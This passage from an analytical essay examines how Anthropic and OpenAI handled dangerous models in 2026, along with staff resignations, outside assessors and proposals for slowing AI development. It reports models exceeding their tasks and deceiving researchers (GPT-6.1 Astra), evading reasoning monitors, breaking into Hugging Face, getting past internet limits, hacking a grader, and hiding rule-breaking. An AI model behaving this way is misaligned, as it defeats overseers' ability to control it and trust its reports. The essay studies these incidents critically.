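Nobody could know how long the head start would last. On 7 August, four months after the announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing work on a model called Astra because of its cyber abilities. OpenAI's concern suggests that defenders had months rather than years, though it does not prove that Astra was as skilled as Mythos Preview. GPT-2's staged release had given a similar amount of time.

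One objection to giving the model to a few large companies is that it gave them a commercial advantage. Google and Microsoft, which sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's, could secure their software with a tool that smaller competitors could not buy. Restricting the model to cybersecurity limited this advantage but did not remove it, since secure software is easier to sell. However, billions of people use these companies' products and benefit when the companies fix security flaws. The Linux Foundation's participation answers more of the objection because anyone can use the open-source software it supports. A town council or hospital with its own custom-built software gets less from the arrangement. Those organisations also had no say in the decision, although it could harm them, so Glasswing did more for anticipation than for inclusion.

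As with GPT-2, the warning also worked as advertising, and Glasswing introduced Mythos Preview to some of the largest possible customers. But the case for dismissing the warning as publicity is weaker than it was in 2019. Outsiders then had to rely on OpenAI's samples and claims, while the British government's institute ran its own test of Mythos Preview and found a large increase in ability. Anthropic also gave up general sales of its best model. Its gain from the publicity is a reason to check the warning, but companies can profit from true warnings too.

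### What changed with Fable 5

Anthropic ended the complete restriction after nine weeks. On 9 June it released the next model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards and was available for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing.

In April, Anthropic had limited who could use the model. In June it let everyone use it but restricted what most of them could do, because it had become more confident in its safeguards. The danger was no smaller, since Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever trained. The US government briefly made Anthropic withdraw both versions, but by November other organisations could apply for Mythos too.

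This was a sensible use of the time, because the April card had listed safeguards for later models as one reason to study a model that Anthropic would not sell. It also made safety depend on those safeguards. Withholding a model works even if the model would do anything a criminal asked, whereas Fable's safeguards have to recognise dangerous requests, including disguised ones, without refusing too many harmless ones. A biology student or a programmer checking their own code might ask for much the same thing as an attacker. Meta's Galactica had shown in 2022 how badly a crude filter can handle legitimate questions.

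### OpenAI's pause and the cancelled launch

OpenAI first restricted an Astra model because of what it could do. Axios described the slowdown in August as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing progress on one of its own models over cyber concerns. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily. In a later post about preparing Astra for release, OpenAI said it had paused a large training run and restarted it on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. It continued to hold back some smaller runs.

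The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards results the developers want. This can make a model better at working alone for long periods, so pausing the run may limit that ability as well as delay a launch. OpenAI also strengthened its protections against misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, using separate programs to detect them, and looking for abuse afterwards. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

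GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to follow in October, but OpenAI cancelled it over safety concerns, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). People expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. Instead it failed to follow instructions in internal tests, acted beyond its assigned tasks, and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI told the press the model "didn’t quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

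The model had two main failings: it acted without authorisation, and it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Each makes the other more serious. A user can often undo an agent's unauthorised actions if the agent reports them accurately, and there is less damage to undo if an agent misreports its work but stays within its limits. When an agent exceeds its limits and misreports what it did, the user may not know there is anything to undo, and is even less likely to notice if the agent's main selling point is that it needs no supervision.

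In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the model that GPT-6.1 was meant to improve on, OpenAI had reported that Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also reported that Astra-class models could, in tests, evade the programs it uses to check the reasoning they write out as they work for bad behaviour. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors, so it showed that the model could do so, not that it would do so unprompted.

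GPT-6 Astra stayed within its limits better than its predecessor, but GPT-6.1 Astra, the cancelled version, then failed at the same thing, so a developer can't assume that each model will behave better than the last. A failed test is also more informative than a passed one, because a model that passes may have misbehaved without being detected.

The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" leaves out how often the model overstepped, in which tests, and what rate OpenAI would have accepted. California's law requires a public safety report only when a model is deployed, so cancelling a model removes the duty to publish one. A developer can still choose to publish a report, as the Mythos Preview card shows.

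### Dangerous users and unreliable agents

Anthropic worried mainly about how people would use Mythos Preview. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behavior, which could have harmed a well-meaning customer as easily as anyone else.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | An attacker uses the model to exploit software | The model exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions |
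| Would careful choice of users help? | Yes, if the partners are trustworthy and keep their access secure | Very little |
| Would more time help? | Yes, while defenders repair their software | Only if the developer improves the model |
| Decision | Access for selected partners | No release |
| Later models | Fable 5 for general use, Mythos 5 for partners | GPT-6.2 Astra |

A version of Glasswing for GPT-6.1 Astra would have made little sense, because even a trustworthy company cannot rely on an agent that gives it false reports. Cancelling the launch did not remove all the danger, because a model that acts without authorisation can do harm while its developer is still testing it. For this reason, Anthropic held its review before staff used Mythos Preview widely.

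The two cases are more alike than the companies' public explanations suggest. Early versions of Mythos Preview had also broken rules and hidden it, which Anthropic addressed with further training. OpenAI had slowed the first Astra model over the same kind of cyber risk that kept Mythos Preview off the market. Each company therefore faced both problems in the same year, and publicly gave the one that led it to hold a model back.

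Commercial interest affected the two decisions differently. Customers would have paid for Mythos Preview's skill, so Anthropic gave up revenue by withholding it. An agent that ignores instructions and misreports its work is a faulty product, so OpenAI might have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even if it cared only about its reputation. OpenAI also had less to lose, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation. These circumstances don't make the cancellation wrong, but they make it weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety and profit conflicted. The August pause is better evidence because it delayed OpenAI's most capable model.

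### Robinson's case against iterative deployment

On 3 October, five days after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, David Robinson explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned from the company. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities.

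Robinson was criticizing iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive systems to the public and correcting problems as they appear in use. OpenAI has defended the practice in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company said it once expected a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. On that view, developers should treat weak models with extreme caution, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of improving systems, in which developers learn from each one how to make the next one safe and society has time to adapt.

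Robinson replied that this amounts to trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He added that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. It is hard to dispute that failures will occur, since a method that finds faults by using a system must let some through. His claim that they grow is more important, because OpenAI's argument depends on each failure being small enough to learn from.

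The Chinese technology site ifanr (2026) summarised Robinson's evidence. During the summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of the code-sharing site Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI knowing. OpenAI then tightened its security. Later, a model in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, although OpenAI had designed it to do so. Because neither model was on sale, the incidents provide little evidence about releasing models to the public. But they extend Robinson's criticism to how OpenAI trains and tests models, which cancelling a launch does not fix.

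Robinson's argument for a different approach started from a warning by Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano had written that rapidly improving AI created a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson reasoned that if Christiano was right, the time for trial and error was over, and developers would have to get things nearly right the first time, because an irreversible mistake would leave no chance to try again.

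He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power stations and busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If the same rushed team sets up all three, or one wrong setting can disable them all, the real figure may be much closer to one in ten. The monitor incident shows that a layer can detect a problem without stopping it.

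Robinson said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or managing risk in the financial system. He wrote, "AI companies don’t know how – but other people do" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). This is one of his more useful criticisms because OpenAI could act on it quickly by hiring such people, and outsiders could see whether it had.

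The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Engineers understand why a reactor overheats and can calculate how much cooling it needs. Aviation and nuclear power also became safer partly by learning from accidents, so they don't offer a clear alternative to trial and error. Robinson's second demand addresses some of this. He wanted a new science of alignment before companies build significantly stronger models, because the field does not yet have a complete definition of alignment and models can increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them. Better procedures can prevent a mistake in setting up a monitor, but developers would still need to know what a safe result looks like.

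Robinson thought that new rules and laws would not be enough because the deeper problem was culture, which he called "broken" in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. In his view, Silicon Valley succeeds through extreme confidence, but dangerous technology requires humility. He attributed errors like those of the summer to how quickly and flexibly staff worked, according to an AFP report relayed by Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026). He praised his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but wrote that the company was not careful enough as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

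He ended by writing that some enthusiasts for superintelligence imagine a good future in which machines regard New York or Chicago much as people regard an anthill. He did not want his children to live in that future, and he thought organisations had to remember how to treat people well before they could teach a superintelligence to do so. His argument comes closer to reflexivity, in the responsible innovation sense, than most of the system cards do, because he questioned what the companies were trying to build as well as how safely they were building it.

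### OpenAI's reply and its critics inside the company

OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. According to Constantin, it also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The cancelled launch and the August pause are evidence that it was at least trying to do this. The rest of the reply does not quite answer Robinson's argument, because it lists improved guardrails, and he had already described a company that improves its guardrails when it finds problems.

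According to ifanr, some online commenters attacked Robinson's motives. They wanted former employees to disclose how many shares they owned and had sold, and some suspected that frightening claims about AI were marketing for OpenAI's planned stock market listing. Others replied that people without savings can rarely afford to speak out, and that having savings does not make someone wrong. Robinson's finances are relevant to how much weight to give his impression of the culture, but not to whether a monitoring system failed to shut down a model.

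His account of the culture was one person's, but other staff shared some of his worries. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed shortly before his essay appeared wrote to the company's oversight bodies to warn that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with independent safety organisations, which had been normal until then. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, in breach of its policies.

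The three had an interest in defending their own conduct, and outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the information was. Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, said the company had not disclosed enough to justify such a serious step. Whoever was right, the letter raises a concern about outside testing. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluation group, in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. If employees do not know what they may tell outside testers, the testers will learn less, however many the company invites.

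### Outside assessors and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The arrangement includes discussions with employees, a procedure for resolving disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, and rules about publication.

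Assessors inside the company can examine things that no system card contains, such as whether a monitor shuts a model down. They also depend on the company for access, so the rules on disputes and publication are very important. If outsiders have the right to publish an unwelcome finding, they have some influence over a launch, because customers and regulators can read it. They would have more influence with a right to delay the launch, but evaluating a company's safeguards does not by itself include that right.

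By November OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra. Given the cancellation of GPT-6.1, it is fairly clear that to justify this release OpenAI would have to show how both models performed on the tests GPT-6.1 failed, and what result counted as a pass. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI improved the model or lowered the passing standard. OpenAI would also need evidence that GPT-6.2 had learned to stay within its limits, and not merely to recognise a test. Assessors with access to the model and its monitors could contribute most to gathering that evidence.

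## Can a company's own ethics research answer its critics?

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model in 2026, and both kept building stronger ones. An ethics analysis can help a company decide how to release a model, but it rarely explains why the company should build it at all. The companies justify building models with three general arguments, each of which combines a factual claim with a value judgement.

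| Defence | Factual premise | Value premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Some dangers appear only in the strongest models, so researchers have to study those models | Learning to prevent these dangers is worth the risk of building the models | Companies that care about safety should build them |
| Competition | Others will build powerful AI anyway, and a careful leader makes them more careful | It is right to join a dangerous race if doing so makes the outcome less bad | Careful companies should stay at the front |
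| Gradual exposure | Society adapts better to many small steps than to one large one | Some harm now is an acceptable price for less harm later | Companies should release systems as they develop them |

Evidence can test the factual premises. The value premises are moral and political questions, on which a company has no special authority.

### Studying danger in the strongest models

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a pause had made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

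Nobody in 2023 could have studied behaviour like the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, because the models of the time could not have organised anything similar. Amodei writes that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading their work.

Researchers could test the premise more generally by trying to reproduce the main safety findings from the newest models on models a year or two older. If most reappeared, that would show that safety research depends less on frontier models than the companies claim. The record so far is mixed. Researchers learned a great deal from GPT-2, whose weights were public, about how models leak training data, but OpenAI needed its Astra models to learn how well those models could evade its monitors.

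Even if safety researchers need access to strong models, they do not have to work for the company that built them, and the company does not have to start on the next model straight away. Amodei himself uses the gold mine as a reason to slow down, because he believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The more researchers can still learn from today's models, the less this defence justifies rushing to build their successors.

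### Staying ahead of less careful rivals

Amodei wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can improve the whole industry through a "Race to the Top". In his view, the company publishes safety techniques that others can copy, and its good practices attract staff and customers, so rivals have to match them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then usually take more interest in it.

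Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The benefit of Anthropic's example and the harm from a faster race could cancel out. Suppose the industry would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without Anthropic. If Anthropic's example cut that risk by a fifth, it would fall to 8%. If the faster race then raised the risk by a quarter, it would return to 10%. Nobody has measured either effect, so Amodei is relying on his own judgement of a strategy he chose when he says that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy".

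The claim that others will build the same thing anyway is easier to check. It was true of GPT-2, which outsiders matched within months. But copying a model is easier than building the first one, and far fewer organisations can afford to train a frontier model today.

The claim about good influence also has some support, since most leading labs now publish system cards. But California's law requires such reports from the largest developers, so imitation explains only part of the change. Most of the companies that appeared in the Foundation Model Transparency Index in both 2024 and 2025 also scored lower the second time, which is difficult to reconcile with a race to the top, at least on disclosure.

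Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the recruits' stories are reliable. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice they think it values, which would give its rivals a false idea of what matters in recruitment. His main objection is that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers Anthropic's own standards far too low for the safety gains to justify this. He also notes that Amodei admits in a footnote that a company can raise others' standards without being in the lead. If so, a careful company could accept second place and do less to speed up the field.

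The argument about authoritarian governments depends on how large the American lead is. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepts that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Rivalry with China may still be a reason not to stop, but by Amodei's own account it is a weak reason to skip safety tests.

### Giving society time to adapt

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition lets people "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low". It also expected governments to use the time to put regulation in place.

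Mollen (2025) gives the argument its best support in *LLMs beyond the lab*, although he criticizes how companies test AI on the public. Laboratory tests mainly cover abilities that researchers already know about, and laboratory conditions differ from those in a school or an office. Tests of "fairness" or "safety" often lack a clear definition of either. No test of a model alone can measure its effect on jobs. Forecasts are unreliable too, so some knowledge comes only from use. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 fits this account, since customers misused the model in ways the company had not expected.

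The defence works only if institutions adapt between releases and early failures stay small. The first condition has not held very well. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, and companies had released several generations of stronger models by then. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in the years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". David Robinson disputed the second condition when he left OpenAI, arguing that failures grow as the systems do.

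The essay on policy also contains evidence that society can learn from a model without its general release. Amodei names Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never released to the public, as perhaps the clearest demonstration that AI is now dangerous enough to need binding rules, and reports that many policymakers have become more willing to act. Ordinary use reveals things that restricted testing misses, but a company that only wants to warn society about a model does not have to sell it.

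### Ethics washing and its opposite

Critics often accuse companies of ethics washing. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti described how technology companies use the language of ethics to make self-regulation look sufficient. She also warned critics against the opposite mistake of dismissing all ethical work as public relations, which she called "ethics bashing". In her view, both sides treat ethics only as a means to an end. Moral philosophy also helps people work out what they owe one another, and critics need it to explain what a company has done wrong.

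Her warning is a reason to judge each piece of work by its content and effects. The accusation of ethics washing is weak where an analysis changed what a company did, as Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview apparently did. It is stronger where a company published advice and went ahead regardless, as OpenAI did when forecasters suggested delaying GPT-4. DeepMind's risk report came too late to affect Gopher's training, but other researchers built on it, so calling it ethics washing would overlook most of its value.

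Ethics washing also includes using ethics to avoid regulation. Anthropic has a good reply to this charge, because Amodei is asking for regulation. He wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, including his own company's. Some critics answer that large companies welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of this. His proposal would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which would spare most small companies.

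The companies have no comparable answer to the charge of selective reporting. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights an admission in Amodei's September essay. Amodei notes that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball, who grades companies' documentation every week, takes this as confirmation that a long report can be incomplete. Amodei proposes to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which amounts to agreeing that its own reports are not enough.

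### What company researchers study

Google's review of "sensitive topics" shows how a company can control research by altering finished papers. Companies also influence research earlier, by choosing which projects to fund, and this leaves no edits to leak. Mollen cites research by Jurowetzki and colleagues, who argue that as AI research moves from universities to companies, private interests can narrow the choice of subjects. Topics that matter to society but not to the company may get little money.

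*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, compared safety and reliability research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that from six American universities. The researchers drew on 1,178 safety and reliability papers, which they found among 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release, particularly alignment and testing, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The researchers also found large gaps in research on subjects such as healthcare, finance, misinformation, addictive design and copyright.

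Published papers are an imperfect measure of a company's research, because it may study how people use its products and not publish the results. Companies might concentrate on unreleased models because nobody else can study them, but they also hold the records of everyday use, so by the same reasoning they should publish a great deal about that too. Commercial and legal risk is a more convincing explanation for some of the gaps. A paper on how a chatbot misleads patients or reproduces copyrighted text could help someone sue the company that published it.

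*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compares companies' own reports with evaluations by outsiders. It covers 186 company reports and seven kinds of social impact, including bias, privacy and environmental effects. On average, a company report addressed 2.3 of the seven. Companies covered sensitive content best, but half of their reports contained nothing on it, and 92% contained nothing on the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content.

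Outsiders filled some of these gaps. They produced more than four-fifths of the evaluations of sensitive content, which anyone with access to a model can test. They produced none on labour, presumably because they cannot see whom a company employs or on what terms. Company reporting is therefore most valuable on subjects that only the company knows about, but nearly all the companies reported nothing on labour.

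Neither study measures whether publishing an ethics analysis makes the public trust a company more, although critics who accuse companies of ethics washing assume that it does. A randomised experiment could test this by showing everyone the same launch announcement, with a thorough system card for one group, an equally long but uninformative one for another, and no card for a third. If both cards raised trust equally, a company could gain trust without investigating its models properly. If only the thorough card raised trust, companies would have a commercial reason to do that investigation.

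### Publishing a risk does not obtain consent

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the leading companies "admit their products pose catastrophic risks", offer no convincing technical solutions, and keep racing (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Being honest about a danger does not give a company the right to expose other people to it.

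A warning helps to justify a risk when the people warned can refuse to take it. A surgeon explains the dangers of an operation so that the patient can decide whether to have it. According to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the technology carries existential risks. An investor who reads this can decide not to buy the shares. But a catastrophe would also harm people who never use AI, and no document gives them a way to refuse the risk.

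Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a similar point in comments reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He said that some experts put the chance that AI will destroy civilisation at 2–20% and others at more than 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about the risk of a bridge collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately.

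One serious reply the companies can make is that delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Anyone who wants to slow AI down has to consider the people who would die waiting. But the people who would benefit are not always the people at risk, and a company that profits from going ahead is badly placed to decide between them.

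The other reply is that societies impose many risks without asking each person. Aircraft, for example, fly over houses whose owners never agreed to it. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, cars and drugs, which are essential to modern life but can kill many people if badly designed. But in those industries, public authorities decide how much risk is acceptable, and courts can make negligent manufacturers pay damages. The comparison therefore justifies building dangerous AI only under similar control. Amodei accepts this. He wants testing modelled on aviation, and would keep companies liable for harm even when they have followed the rules.

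### Responsible innovation in companies that compete

The framework for responsible innovation suits publicly funded science better than business. A public funder could postpone the SPICE climate-engineering trial, but an AI company answers to investors, and a rival may overtake it during a delay.

Researchers who study business noticed this problem before the current AI boom. *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation* (Blok and Lemmens, 2015) pointed out that companies invest in new products partly because they know something their competitors do not. A company that discussed its plans openly with everyone affected could lose that advantage. *Responsible innovation in business* (Brand and Blok, 2019) found a similar conflict between the public deliberation the framework relies on and market competition.

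The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025) applies this criticism to AI. OpenAI's o1 and Deep Research tools prepared the text, and Andrew Maynard, the initiative's director, reviewed and edited it. The paper argues that responsible innovation assumes "time to think, openness to share, and collective deliberation", and that a race between secretive labs and rival governments removes all three. Its test case is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, so much of the argument is about what might happen. It also cites some real events, such as companies cutting their ethics teams and the labs ignoring the 2023 call for a pause. It concludes that responsible innovation is insufficient on its own, but not obsolete.

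Competition damages some of the four demands more than others. A company can anticipate harms in secret, and has good commercial reasons to do so if the harms would upset customers. It can also examine its own assumptions in private, though its staff may find it awkward to question the product that funds their salaries. Responsiveness is harder because stopping costs money. Competition damages inclusion most, since the public cannot help decide about a model it does not know exists.

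Mollen's criticism concerns what happens once the model leaves the laboratory. When researchers test AI in everyday settings, people may not know they are part of a study. Those who do know may be unable to opt out, for instance if the test is at work or in a government office. Researchers may not know who was harmed, so they cannot compensate anyone. The company often keeps what it learns to itself, while the public bears the risk. Mollen also doubts that early warnings always lead to repairs, because engineers cannot redesign a language model after each accident as they would a toaster.

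Research ethics rules, such as committee review, generally bind university scientists but often do not apply to companies. Under the EU's AI Act, researchers who test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside regulatory sandboxes need informed consent and a registered plan. Mollen thinks such compulsory rules give companies a real incentive to comply, but may reduce ethics to a checklist. Voluntary training might change how researchers think, but it would protect nobody if a company ignored it.

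A company that defends a launch as the best way to learn about its model is describing research on the public, even though an ordinary product launch is not necessarily an experiment. It is then fair to ask why nobody outside the company had to approve that research.

### Who should be able to stop a model

Jasper Jackson wrote in Transformer that scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra looked like a good decision, but that OpenAI shouldn't be the one to make it. Most proposals for reform would move some of the power to make such decisions outside the company.

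| Proposal | Who could stop or slow a model | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review with power to delay | Outside assessors | Full access, and powers the company cannot withdraw | A company that invites assessors can limit what they may do |
| Government licensing | A public agency | A law and enough technical experts | Politicians could favour some companies or punish others |
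| Coordinated slowdown | The leading developers or their governments, together | Ways to check compliance, and permission under competition law | Anyone who cheats gains an advantage |
| Resignation by safety staff | Nobody directly | Enough people leaving to affect the company | Less careful people may replace them |

Anthropic has committed to a form of independent review. Amodei promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. By November they had started work. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Bank supervisors are backed by a regulator's legal powers, but Anthropic's evaluators and OpenAI's outside assessors have only the powers those companies agreed to give them.

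Amodei's licensing proposal would supply some of the missing power. A government agency or government-authorised private organisations would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. To prevent abuse, the government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas. That limit is sensible, given how the American government has treated Anthropic, but it leaves out bias, privacy and most of the other social harms DeepMind listed in 2021.

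The American government has so far preferred voluntary agreements. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that on 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that two weeks later the signatories of an open letter asked for much stronger oversight, and for companies to make AI security breaches public.

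A coordinated slowdown addresses the companies' most common excuse, that a developer who stops alone merely falls behind. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a five-step scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work. The developers then study the danger and add precautions. They resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. No company gains when a rival's model fails, because everyone stops. The scheme also gives each developer a reason to hide a failure, so it would need outside testers.

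Many employees of the leading AI companies want the option of slowing down. In July 2026, 1,224 of them signed the Pacing the Frontier petition. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. In an early count, the signatories included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. These are small shares, although the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Soares thought the petition played down the danger. Its moderation probably explains why so many signed, but also makes the signatures weak evidence of support for slowing down now.

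In November Amodei went further and proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human limits on the pace. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also delayed some training. Amodei still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. Competition law is one obstacle to a broader slowdown, because companies that agree to hold back together could face prosecution or lawsuits. Only governments can remove that obstacle, so the companies have a point when they say they cannot coordinate a slowdown by themselves, although competition law does not prevent any of them from delaying its own model.

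### Whether safety staff should leave

On 8 October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded employees to leave the leading companies. He addressed "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", and wrote that he had once ignored warnings about his own research because he wanted to continue it. He argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

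Bengio rejected the argument that America must beat China, or that one company must beat another, because he believes none of them is ready to build such AI safely. If he is right, it matters much less who builds it first. But he needs a strong version of this claim, because if one company were even somewhat less likely than the others to cause a disaster, its lead would still have some value.

He also has an interest in the outcome. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI, and told his readers that it lacks "time, and people like you". This hardly discredits his argument, since he had disclosed the interest and people who leave need somewhere to go. But LawZero is competing with the companies for these researchers.

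Bengio conceded that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. Some work can only be done inside a company, such as deciding what values Anthropic trains its Claude models to have. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was joining the company to help design their character. He said he had shown the post to communications staff at his old and new employers, though he was speaking only for himself.

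Employees can voice concerns publicly without resigning. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction, important colleagues who stayed at the company publicly agreed with him, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Their support made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a lone malcontent. But a company can tolerate a lot of public worry from employees who continue to build its models.

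Others stay in their jobs because they worry about who would replace them. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take over if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The strength of this reason depends on the job and on how many people leave at once. A company could easily replace a junior engineer with somebody equally careful, but might struggle to replace the few people with the authority to delay a launch. Hiring one new researcher is routine, but losing the 546 Anthropic employees in the early count of signatories would cripple the company's work, including its work on safety.

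Resignations can also have effects outside the company. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's announcement. Amodei published his call for a slower pace three days later, but he gave other reasons, and the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed people across the industry. A person can also resign only once, so the next warning has to come from someone else.

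Benton still wanted to check Anthropic's work after he left the company. He joined the evaluation group METR because he thought the public would never support restraint while the companies' most advanced work remained hidden. He warned that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. He no longer has the conflict of interest he had as an employee, but he gave up his inside access, and how much he can now examine depends largely on what the companies agree to show METR.
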